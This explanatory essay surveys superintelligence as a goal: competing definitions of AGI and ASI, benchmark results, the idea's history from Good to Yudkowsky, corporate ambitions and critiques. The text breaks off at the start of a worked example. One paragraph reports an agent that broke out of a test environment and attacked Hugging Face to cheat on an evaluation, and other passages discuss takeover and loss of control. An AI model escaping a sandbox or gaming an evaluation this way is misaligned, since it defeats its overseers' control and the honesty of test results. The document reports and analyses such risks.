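# Superintelligence as a goal: the argument that human-level AI is not enough

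## Human-level AI, superintelligence and the range between them

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability in virtually all mental work. Some AI developers and thinkers hold that AI as capable as a person would change little. They believe the largest gains, such as very cheap energy or the end of most disease, require systems far more capable than any human, so they see superintelligence as the proper goal.

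The argument rests on a claim about returns to intelligence, meaning how much more gets achieved when more intelligence is applied to a problem and all else stays fixed. If returns stay high well past the human range, stopping at the human level gives up most of the benefit. If they fall off, the usual reason will be a bottleneck, which is an input such as experiments, materials, permits or time that limits the result no matter how much intelligence is applied. Critics of the goal also worry about alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. If alignment fails in a very capable system, the result could be loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests.

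The argument that human-level AI is not enough depends on being able to tell it from superintelligence. People use both terms loosely, and the argument looks stronger or weaker depending on where they set the threshold for each.

### Human-level AI

Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but the field has no agreed definition of the term. Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, collected the definitions that companies use. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, while Microsoft describes the common view as AI that matches human performance at all tasks. These definitions differ widely on whether AI must match or outperform people, and on whether it must do so at most tasks or all of them. The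 companies also don't specify whether "human" means the best person at each task, a person picked at random or some average of everybody.

Some definitions of advanced AI are economic. According to leaked documents that Fletcher and Vu Khan discuss, Microsoft and OpenAI tied the declaration of AGI to $100 billion in profits. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers a hiring test, under which AI becomes "transformative" once agents could win half of all jobs, weighted by pay, from employers who do not know the candidate is a machine. Such definitions determine contractual obligations and influence what companies measure. An announcement that AGI has arrived therefore means little unless one knows whose definition the speaker is using.

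*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), sets a more workable bar by defining AGI as a system with roughly the ability of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The paper adds that current models already beat people at many tasks but fall short on generality, so the first system to reach the median on most tasks will be far above it on some.

The same researchers relate their terms to a scale that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, proposed in *Levels of AGI* (2023). The scale rates a system separately on performance and generality, so a narrow program can reach the top level for performance. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is the standard example of such specialised AI, which is built for one domain and may be superhuman in it. The levels for general systems are as follows.

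| Level in Morris and colleagues | Performance required | Nearest term in Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Below AGI |
| Competent | At least the median of skilled adults | AGI |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Between AGI and superintelligence |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Between AGI and superintelligence |
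| Superhuman | Better than every individual human | Close to superintelligence, but with a lower bar |

Morris and colleagues compare AI systems with "skilled adults", which makes their scale stricter than it looks. They would compare a model's English prose only with that of people who are fluent and literate in English. A system at the median of that group is better than the typical person at the task, so "competent" is a slightly higher bar than "median human".

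### Superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues require an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be general, which rules out AlphaFold and the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and to outperform large groups of people. Their comparison is with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years. A superintelligence would reliably do better than that group on virtually any problem, in perhaps a tenth of the time, or one year. A group of 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 years of skilled work, about the effort of a whole research field or a large corporation.

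The imagined experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because people with better tools can do more. Without a fixed date, a large enough group of humans could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then giving it the work. Genewein and colleagues also consider a different test, under which a system counts as superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it makes no difference to the result. They set this test aside because it might put the bar much higher and could mislead people. Humans could go on contributing through their own AI tools long after machines had overtaken them unaided. People might also wrongly conclude from the test that humans would no longer be needed to decide which results are worth having.

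Expert-level AI falls between human-level AI and superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues grant that a system that matched human experts in a broad range of fields, without surpassing them in any, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. No human is an expert in everything. Someone who says that "human-level" AI would disappoint may be thinking of a tireless office worker or of a machine that is at once a good oncologist, patent lawyer and materials chemist, and these systems would have very different capabilities.

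In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead distinguished three kinds of superintelligence by what makes a system superior. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer, roughly as a human is cleverer than a chimpanzee. For Genewein and colleagues, a superintelligence may be a single system or a collective of millions of copies.

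Bostrom's division shows a weakness in the argument for going beyond human level. Human-level AI might itself provide speed and numbers, given enough computers. A mind of ordinary ability that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would do a thousand years of thinking in one year. So the claim that human-level AI is not enough has to be about quality, or else say that speed and numbers help less than one would expect. There is some support for the second version. Genewein and colleagues observe that running more copies of a model does not make any single copy more intelligent, and that larger groups need more coordination, which may quickly cancel the gains. But they also think that organisations of digital workers could be collectively much more capable than their members, and nobody yet has a reliable rule for how the ability of a group of AI agents grows with its size.

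### Intelligence as a continuum

Behind these informal bars stands a formal measure. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2007. Their idea was to define intelligence as the ability to do well across as many different tasks as possible, with no reference to humans at all. The Legg-Hutter score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

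where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could in principle simulate. An environment here is a world together with a task: it responds to what the agent does and pays out rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect there, on a scale that cannot exceed 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Simple environments have short programs and so count for more. Each extra bit halves the weight, and an environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another counts for about a thousandth as much.

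On the Legg-Hutter measure, an agent that learns to predict a repeating pattern scores in some heavily weighted environments. One that can also play games, plan a route and cope with an opponent scores higher. The score is a single number, and the formula includes no marker for human level. Human-level AI and superintelligence are therefore two regions of the same scale, which continues past both to a theoretical maximum. Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent, has that maximum score. It treats every computable world as a hypothesis, initially gives simpler ones more credence, updates its credences as it observes more and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

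But no computer can run AIXI or calculate the score exactly, so nobody has placed a person or a language model on the line. Critics can also fairly object that most computable worlds interest no one. Genewein and colleagues reply that one could restrict the sum to tasks of present or future human interest, though many of the theorems that prove AIXI optimal would then no longer hold. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length, a choice that matters little in the limit but may matter a good deal in practice. Fletcher and Vu Khan object more broadly that such an abstract measure leaves out the resources and institutions that any real intelligence would depend on.

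In deciding whether to aim past human level, the score is useful mainly for countering the intuition that the human mind is a kind of natural ceiling. It does not provide an estimate of the resources needed to go beyond that level. Known algorithms that approximate AIXI by brute force need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in the score. This is not encouraging, although practical AI does not use that kind of brute force.

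### What digital minds gain from more computing power

Genewein and colleagues give a more concrete reason to doubt that AI will settle at the human level. The makers of an AI system have its full description as code and data, and no one has anything like this for a brain. This difference gives AI several advantages, all of which grow as computers improve.

Speed is the most familiar advantage AI systems can have over people. Today's language models can take in several books within seconds, and more computing power lets a system think faster or explore more lines of thought at once. A machine's working memory can also be far larger than a person's, and current models have memorised large parts of the internet. An AI system can move to better hardware, even mid-task, or spread itself over many machines.

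Unlike people, AI systems can be copied. Training a surgeon takes well over a decade and produces one surgeon. A developer who has trained one capable system can start a million instances of it, each with the same skills and memories, pause them when demand falls and restore them later from a backup. The copies can then pool what they learn. People have to put their experience into words, which listeners may misunderstand, whereas identical AI systems can exchange full recordings of what happened to them, or even the numerical adjustments that learning made to their internal settings.

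How fast these advantages grow depends on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends of the past decade. Each year, hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25, which they round down to ten. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, enough to run more than one AI instance per living person for every instance that can run today. Small errors in the estimate compound, and investment cannot keep multiplying by 2.5 for long. But even if investment stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work about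 fourfold each year. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost around $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research, could increase all these rates.

Brains still have some advantages over digital computers. Analogue computation could in principle use less energy than digital. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher whom Genewein and colleagues cite, argues that humans form deep abstractions because they communicate so slowly that they have to understand something in order to convey it. A machine that can take in everything may never need to understand it in this way. Models trained on human writing seem to pick up human concepts, but whether they can form new ones from raw data is an open question. The theorems that AI proved in 2026 are evidence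 against the most pessimistic answer, though mathematics is a favourable test because it reaches the model already expressed in human concepts. Greater speed also cannot shorten a process that has to run in real time, such as the course of a disease in a patient.

### Why no single line separates human-level from superhuman

By the autumn of 2026 the best models were above human level in some ways and below it in others. The feats that Genewein and colleagues list include an AI-constructed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Yet leading models still made mistakes that a child would not.

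*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This shows that AI has not reached expert level across freelance work. The score provides almost no evidence about whether AI has reached the level of a typical person, who would presumably fail at most of these projects.

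*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions that almost anyone can answer. Its 544 prompts are simple to explain, straightforward to solve and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try.

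Kelly and colleagues then grouped the prompts into families of four close variants and required consistent success across variants and repeated tries. The average of the top five fell to 85.8%. Much of this fall is to be expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time and errs at random will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. Even so, a small rate of silly errors can ruin a job with a hundred easy steps if every step must be right. The exam favours questions on which failure would be surprising, so its results are weak evidence of how often models fail on easy questions in general.

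Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with it than with text and symbols. Other tests from the same months also found that models struggle with perception. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models according to cause. Misperceiving something in plain view caused 53% of the failures, failing to infer something hidden, such as a person's intention, caused 41%, and faulty abstract reasoning caused only 5%. Different models tended to fail a given task for the same reason. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed the same 16% of items in all three runs, and for counting items the share was 62%. GPT-6 Astra, added later, ranked first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities but trailed a Chinese model, Qwen-3.8-Max, in colour perception.

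*FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement, shows that humans are not ahead on every visual task. On photographs of real scenes, GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than the human participants in every category. Its lead was widest on questions that depended on a measured distance, such as how many objects lie within a certain number of centimetres, where it scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. On simulated scenes, people beat all the standard models. When a question involved movement, people were right 84% of the time if the movement left the answer unchanged and 68.5% of the time if it changed the answer. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the exact margins deserve little weight.

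Genewein and colleagues note that the Legg-Hutter score may rise smoothly as computing power grows while a system's actual abilities remain uneven compared with a human's. A system's total score can pass the human total long before every one of its abilities passes the human level. "AI has reached human level" and "AI is still below human level" can therefore both be true at the same time, about different tasks or different humans. This also makes it harder to write a capability threshold, a measured level of ability at which developers must show specified safeguards before going further. Such a threshold has to name particular abilities, because no test can identify overall human level.

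### "Super intelligence" in US government usage

Since 29 September 2026, American official documents have used "superintelligence" in a different sense. An executive order of that date, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order's full text, printed in the Hindustan Times article *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the same scope that "artificial intelligence" has in an existing statute. According to a law-firm alert, Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, the statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans, which would include a program that suggests films.

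The order does not bind private companies or change existing laws and contracts. President Trump announced in November that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would make the term mandatory. But The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably need formal rulemaking and could face a challenge on free-speech grounds. Trump's own party has been slow to adopt the new name. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* cites a count in which only about one in twelve online posts about AI by Republican politicians used it.

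The term "superintelligence" may still cause confusion. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins SI, whoever wins superintelligence, wins", but it is unclear whether he meant present-day technology or machines beyond any human. According to Business Standard, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies on monitoring and testing advanced models, including those they already sell.

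A clearer federal definition may come, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose one. The proposal goes to the president, and the order does not require anyone to publish it. No text had been published by 4 December. The proposal must reflect the capabilities that the order attributes to "today's frontier systems", so the definition would probably cover AI that already exists.

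## Superintelligence as a declared goal, from 1965 to 2026

People have discussed machines that could outthink every human for about as long as computers have existed. In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, predicted that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers and at some stage take control (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War, went beyond forecasting and argued that humanity needed such a machine soon.

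### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He defined such a machine as one far better than the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

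The intelligence explosion explains how machines might surpass people, but not why human survival should depend on it. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, James Barrat connects Good's opening sentence with the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, which Good thought people could escape only through better thinking. Barrat also sees the influence of Bletchley Park, where early computers had helped defeat Germany, though he grants that the connection to the 1965 paper is not direct.

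Good also gave an early version of the argument that human-level AI is not enough. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that, if such a machine could be built, twice the money would produce an ultraintelligent one. If he was wrong, and each step past human level costs far more than the last, Bowden's objection applies to the ultraintelligent machine too.

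organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes his forecast that someone would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. By 1998 he had changed his mind about the benefits. In a short autobiography for a computing award, which Barrat later published, Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in his earlier claim about the machine should read "extinction". He believed that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

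### The Singularity Institute and Yudkowsky's reversal

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, helped popularise the term "singularity" for the point at which machines overtake people. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth and argued that competition would make it very hard to prevent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer then aged 17, treated the singularity as a goal. His announcement of the essay *Staring Into The Singularity* (1996) included an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach it as fast as possible.

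Yudkowsky gave a reason three years later, in a mailing-list message of December 1999. He wrote that the purpose of AI was to create something substantially smarter than humans and to end human history "before it gets ugly". He feared, for example, that a war fought with nanotechnology could kill everyone. In *The Plan to Singularity*, posted on 1 January 2000, he therefore set a deadline of 2010 for AI, though he preferred 2005. His method was a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and repeatedly redesigns itself, using the intelligence it gains each time to make further improvements. Human-level ability would be a stage it passed through. The plan also called for a commercial AI industry, which would first sell AI as a programming aid, and for a nonprofit institute to support the work.

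Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its first official mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "friendly" meant benevolent towards people. This made superintelligence an organisation's formal aim more than two decades before the large technology companies adopted it.

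Late in 2002, Yudkowsky concluded that his 1997 AI proposals would have killed him and everyone else. He explained the change in his essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). He had once assumed that a sufficiently intelligent AI would be too smart to go wrong. Even after he accepted that designers had to make it friendly, he did not really believe that they could fail. He also came to reject the argument that a careful project must hurry because careless rivals will otherwise finish first. Even the best project in the field is unsafe if its design does not work.

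In 2002 Yudkowsky stopped believing that he was ready to build AI, though he did not give up on building it. The Singularity Institute's mission changed more slowly. In 2007 it became to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AI and to create a research community. In 2013, when the organisation renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, its mission became to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and to build such a system only "as necessary". Before the change of name, the institute had already said that it wanted to make the consequences of an intelligence explosion good and did not know when one would occur.

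By 2025 Yudkowsky wanted nobody to build superintelligence. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) lists Yudkowsky's book with his colleague Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, among the works that predict near-certain disaster. Good and Yudkowsky had both changed their minds about the danger but still believed such machines were possible.

### Companies that adopted the goal

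In one week of June 2024, two business leaders declared superintelligence to be their purpose. Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, told shareholders that he was "born to realize ASI". Daniel (2024), in *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*, reports that Son had in mind a system 10,000 times smarter than the most intelligent person and described his earlier investments as a warm-up. Son also thought that human-level AI would leave most people's lives much as they were. His figure is hard to interpret because there is no accepted unit in which one mind could be 10,000 times as intelligent as another.

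The other was Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI. Hetzner (2024) reported that he was founding Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross, seven months after a failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. SSI declared that it had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". In a statement that appears in The Digital Insider's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new startup aims for ‘safe superintelligence’*, the founders gave safety as their reason for selling nothing before reaching that goal. They planned to increase capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and thought product cycles and short-term commercial pressure would interfere.

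Sutskever qualified this plan in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He still saw value in staying out of the market's daily competition, but said SSI might release something sooner because superintelligence might take a long time and because it would be useful for people to see powerful AI at work. People find it hard to imagine a system they have never used, he argued, and engineers make other technologies safer by putting them into service and correcting the faults. He also redescribed the goal, saying the first superintelligence might resemble a brilliant and eager 15-year-old who knows little at first and learns each job by doing it. On that view, the system would become superintelligent partly through deployment, so it could not quite be finished before release.

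Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) still calls itself a "straight-shot" lab in *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026). *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) noted that the company had no product two years after its launch. Sutskever has changed his view of the best route, but SSI has not yet acted on that change.

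OpenAI took longer to adopt superintelligence as its main aim. Its 2018 charter was about AGI, although by 2023 it also had a team, co-led by Sutskever, working on how to control superintelligence. In January 2025 Altman wrote in his essay *Reflections* that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as traditionally understood, and was beginning to aim beyond that, at superintelligence "in the true sense of the word". His reason was that superintelligent tools could speed up scientific discovery far beyond what people can do alone, and so increase prosperity. That June, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he called OpenAI a superintelligence research company "before anything else".

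In July 2026, Altman said that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that he had begun to think about what comes next (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). He had already described the singularity as a gradual change during which daily life would still feel normal. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed with him, arguing that a singularity would require AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself.

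Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter on "personal superintelligence" in July 2025. He contrasted Meta's aim with that of developers who, he said, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, he argues that superintelligence is most valuable for invention, and that giving it to everyone is the safest course because people and institutions with competing interests will check one another. He gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person could win without deserving to, but if everybody did, courts would be fairer than they are now. In the 2025 letter, Zuckerberg warned that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly, but the company changed course in the 2026 statement, promising to resume some open releases soon.

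In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, told its annual cloud conference that AGI was certain to arrive and was only a starting point. He said the ultimate goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass people in every respect, and he expected it to solve major problems in science and engineering. He also promised to add to Alibaba's three-year plan to invest 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in AI and cloud infrastructure.

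Microsoft followed in November 2025, a month after a new agreement with OpenAI left it free to pursue AGI on its own. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI division, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", his term for very capable AI that works within limits and serves people. He presented it as an alternative to a race towards machines with unlimited autonomy, and his examples of its uses included medical diagnosis and clean energy.

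### Different meanings of the same word

These aims differ in how broad and how capable the AI would be, and in who would direct it. If a Microsoft system diagnosed disease better than any doctor, it could count as a medical superintelligence, but under the strict definition of Genewein and colleagues it would be specialised AI, like AlphaFold. Wu's system would be general and would direct its own improvement, while Zuckerberg wants people to direct most of the world's machine intelligence.

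Zuckerberg uses "superintelligence" in at least two senses within one essay. Some of his examples are modest. His own agent plans baking recipes for him and his daughter and orders the ingredients, and he envisions everyone having a tutor with a doctorate in every subject. Such a tutor would be remarkable, but it could still fall far short of outperforming tens of thousands of coordinated experts. Elsewhere he worries about something much closer to Good's machine, a self-improving AI that could get a hundred times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity and so command more intelligence than everyone else combined.

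A company can therefore meet its own goal without meeting anyone else's. These differences also affect the argument for going beyond human level. If ending most disease requires a system far more capable than any group of experts, a very good personal assistant will not achieve that, even if its maker calls it superintelligence.

### Objections to the goal

The easiest criticism to support is that the goal is vague. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, notes that definitions of AGI range from human-level intelligence to a new form of superhuman life. Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. Changing the target to superintelligence hardly helps, because his announcement of the singularity depends on a definition that others reject.

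Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues made a fuller case in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). They argue that a shared label creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things, makes choices about values look like technical questions, and lets money and circumstance determine which goals researchers pursue. They want the field to state specific goals, pursue several of them, and give more communities a say in choosing them. They write about AGI, but their argument applies at least as well to superintelligence, since no company's use of the word has become standard.

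Supporters can answer that Genewein and colleagues provide a strict definition. A system that met it would be superintelligent by almost anyone's standards. But the definition is of limited use in guiding a laboratory's work, because thousands of experts are hard to assemble as a control group and the definition does not indicate which problems to work on first. A goal such as "cure this disease" is easier to test and gives clearer direction. The objection shows only that a company's progress towards superintelligence is hard to check, not that superintelligence is impossible or undesirable.

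A second group of critics looks at who benefits from the goal. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), O’Sullivan argues that talk of humanity's last invention justifies enormous valuations for companies that have not shown they can support themselves. He adds that warnings of catastrophe also serve these companies by making them look like indispensable guardians. Private investors keep the gains if the breakthroughs come, while the public is left with part of the cost of data centres and redirected industrial policy if they don't. Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, compares the promotion of superintelligence with that of fusion energy, whose promoters always promise utopia after one more round of investment.

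The funding is consistent with the charge. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 new research laboratories that had raised $23 billion between them in two years. Fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. SSI alone had reportedly raised $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. As part of the deal, SSI expects to increase its computing power tenfold with Nvidia's next generation of machines, so Nvidia is paying for some of the demand for its own products. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and Meta's vision of an agent for everybody suits a company whose services already reach billions of people.

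Self-interest cannot explain where the goal came from, however. Good was a professor of statistics, and Yudkowsky was a teenager with a mailing list. Nor does it explain why both later warned that building the machine might kill people. O'Sullivan's argument better explains why an old idea attracted so much capital after 2022. He traces part of its spread to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through careful calculation. Its donors paid for research on AI risk, and some of its members moved into government. Those donations can also distort priorities, but they were not meant to sell chips.

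O'Sullivan's most original objection is that companies and commentators make superintelligence seem inevitable. For decades, he writes, researchers have promised human-level AI within about five to twenty years, which is soon enough to justify spending now but far enough away to postpone accountability. Sutskever had given Patel the same range for superhuman learners two weeks before the essay appeared. The prediction then helps to fulfil itself, O'Sullivan argues, because investors fund what they think is coming, researchers follow the money, and governments hesitate to regulate their national champions. Other uses of AI lose support, and superintelligence comes to look as if it had always been the only option.

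The companies' own arguments partly support O'Sullivan. Zuckerberg writes that any laboratory that does not let AI direct a substantial share of its computing power towards improving itself will fall behind, and that even a one-month delay to American releases could endanger the country's lead. Both claims depend on what rivals do, and rivals can agree to act differently or obey a law that binds them all. But O'Sullivan underrates the difficulty. A laboratory that stops alone may well lose its researchers and customers to one that continues, whether or not anybody talks about destiny. Good's pessimism in 1998 rested on similar competition between countries. Restraint therefore needs coordination, which is harder to achieve than a change of language, but that difficulty does not make superintelligence inevitable.

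O'Sullivan would rather focus on present harms, such as surveillance and the management of workers by software, and let the public decide which kinds of AI to build. Zuckerberg has a similar worry about power in a few hands, but he treats the arrival of superintelligence as settled and argues that companies should build it and distribute it widely.

### Motives, evidence and forecasts

The usual reply to these critics is that a motive does not settle whether a claim is true. A chip maker who profits from the belief that AI will surpass people may still be right, but the motive is a good reason to discount the chip maker's word and look for independent evidence.

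At the end of 2025, El Louadi examined the sequence from Good's intelligence explosion through superintelligence to lethal misalignment, and concluded that nobody had yet observed any of its steps. That judgement now needs some revision. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen steeply. In July 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Its behaviour was misaligned but not lethal. It was still pursuing a task that people had set, and OpenAI was able to shut it down. As for the intelligence explosion, in August 2026 Zuckerberg still described AI that improves itself autonomously as a future development.

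The record of forecasts also only partly supports O'Sullivan's account of a receding horizon. He is right that the early enthusiasts were too optimistic. Good expected his machine before 2000 and Yudkowsky wanted his by 2010, but neither date was met. More recent forecasters have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

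This progress makes it harder to dismiss superintelligence as a sales pitch, but it has no bearing on who should decide whether to build it. Zuckerberg writes that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker on how superintelligence is deployed, and he is giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve safety criteria for new models and check each release against them. As he describes the arrangement, the directors oversee model releases, but Meta, which he controls, still decides whether to pursue superintelligence.

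## The argument that human-level AI would not be enough

Among business leaders who want superintelligence, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank and Eddie Wu of Alibaba have most plainly contrasted what it would do with what human-level AI would do. Neither argued carefully, and both had investments to justify, but their reasoning is clear enough to set out as premises and test.

### Son's and Wu's versions

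Son told SoftBank's annual meeting on 21 June 2024 that if AGI turned out not to be much smarter than people, "then we don't need to change the way of living". Verdict quotes him as calling superintelligence "a totally different story". According to Quartz, he expected it to help with disease, war and even a meteor hitting the Earth.

Son guessed that AGI would be one to ten times as smart as a human, so most of his range lies above human level. It is unclear how much smarter than people he thought AI must be before life changes. In Quartz's account, AGI only has to outsmart people, while in Verdict's it has to be massively smarter. An AI twice as smart as a person would meet Quartz's condition but might not meet Verdict's.

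He pictured superintelligence as many models that talk to one another like neurons in a brain. No single neuron is intelligent, so the extra ability would have to come from the way many parts work together. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that more human-level AI can never produce anything greater.

In his September 2025 speech, Wu said that AGI would do 80% of routine work, leaving people free to create and explore (English transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*). He expected superintelligence to bring "super scientists" and "full-stack super engineers" that would solve open problems in medicine, new materials, sustainable energy and climate, and even make interstellar travel possible. In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, afraw (2025) called the speech the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. Chinese executives had previously talked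 mostly about practical uses.

Wu also explained why AI that learns from people might stop near their level. AI has advanced fastest in writing, mathematics and coding, where people created the knowledge and wrote it down. For most of the physical world, it has only human summaries to learn from. A car company's chief executive plans next year's car from customer surveys and meetings, and an AI that reads the same surveys can do little better. Wu thought that an AI with direct access to all the data from the vehicles could design a far better car. He therefore believed that to surpass humans, AI would need raw data from the world and the ability to improve itself as it learns from that data.

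Every copy of an AI that had learned only from summaries would share its limits. That supports Wu's division of labour, but he did not hold to it consistently. Later in the speech he looked forward to each person having the equivalent of 100 AI chips at work, so that ten hours of effort might yield ten or a hundred times as much. That gain would come from the quantity of AI, and human-level AI could provide much of it.

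### The argument as premises

The reasoning that Son and Wu share comes down to three premises.

1. Some very valuable problems lie beyond human ability.
2. Human-level AI would add labour without adding ability.
3. AI with much greater ability would solve those problems.

If all three are true, anyone who wants those problems solved has a reason to go past human level.

The first premise has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, people would eventually solve the problems, but too late to help anyone now alive. In that case, extra labour might be enough, without anything cleverer than a person. The argument depends on the strong reading, on which no group of people would succeed however long it worked. This is hard to establish, because people's failure to end most disease so far does not show that they never could, and a problem can stay open for decades because few able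 people have tried it.

The third premise fails wherever a bottleneck limits the result. The second premise is the one that rules out stopping at human level. A direct objection to it is that enough fast, cheap copies of a human-level AI might already amount to a superhuman group.

### A country of geniuses

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei imagined millions of copies of one model, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. He called them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which has become the best-known name for this idea.

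Amodei had in mind copies of a model smarter than a Nobel laureate in most of the relevant fields. A country of typical people in a data centre would be much less promising, because people who cannot follow a research paper could not write a good one, even if a million of them worked together. The reply to Son and Wu is therefore stronger for AI at the level of human experts than for AI at the level of a typical person.

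With expert copies, though, labour becomes hard to distinguish from ability. A company of engineers can design an airliner, which none of them could do alone, because each contributes a part. Whether copies of an AI would gain as much from working together depends on how well their efforts combine.

### A worked example

A simple formula makes this dependence visible. Let

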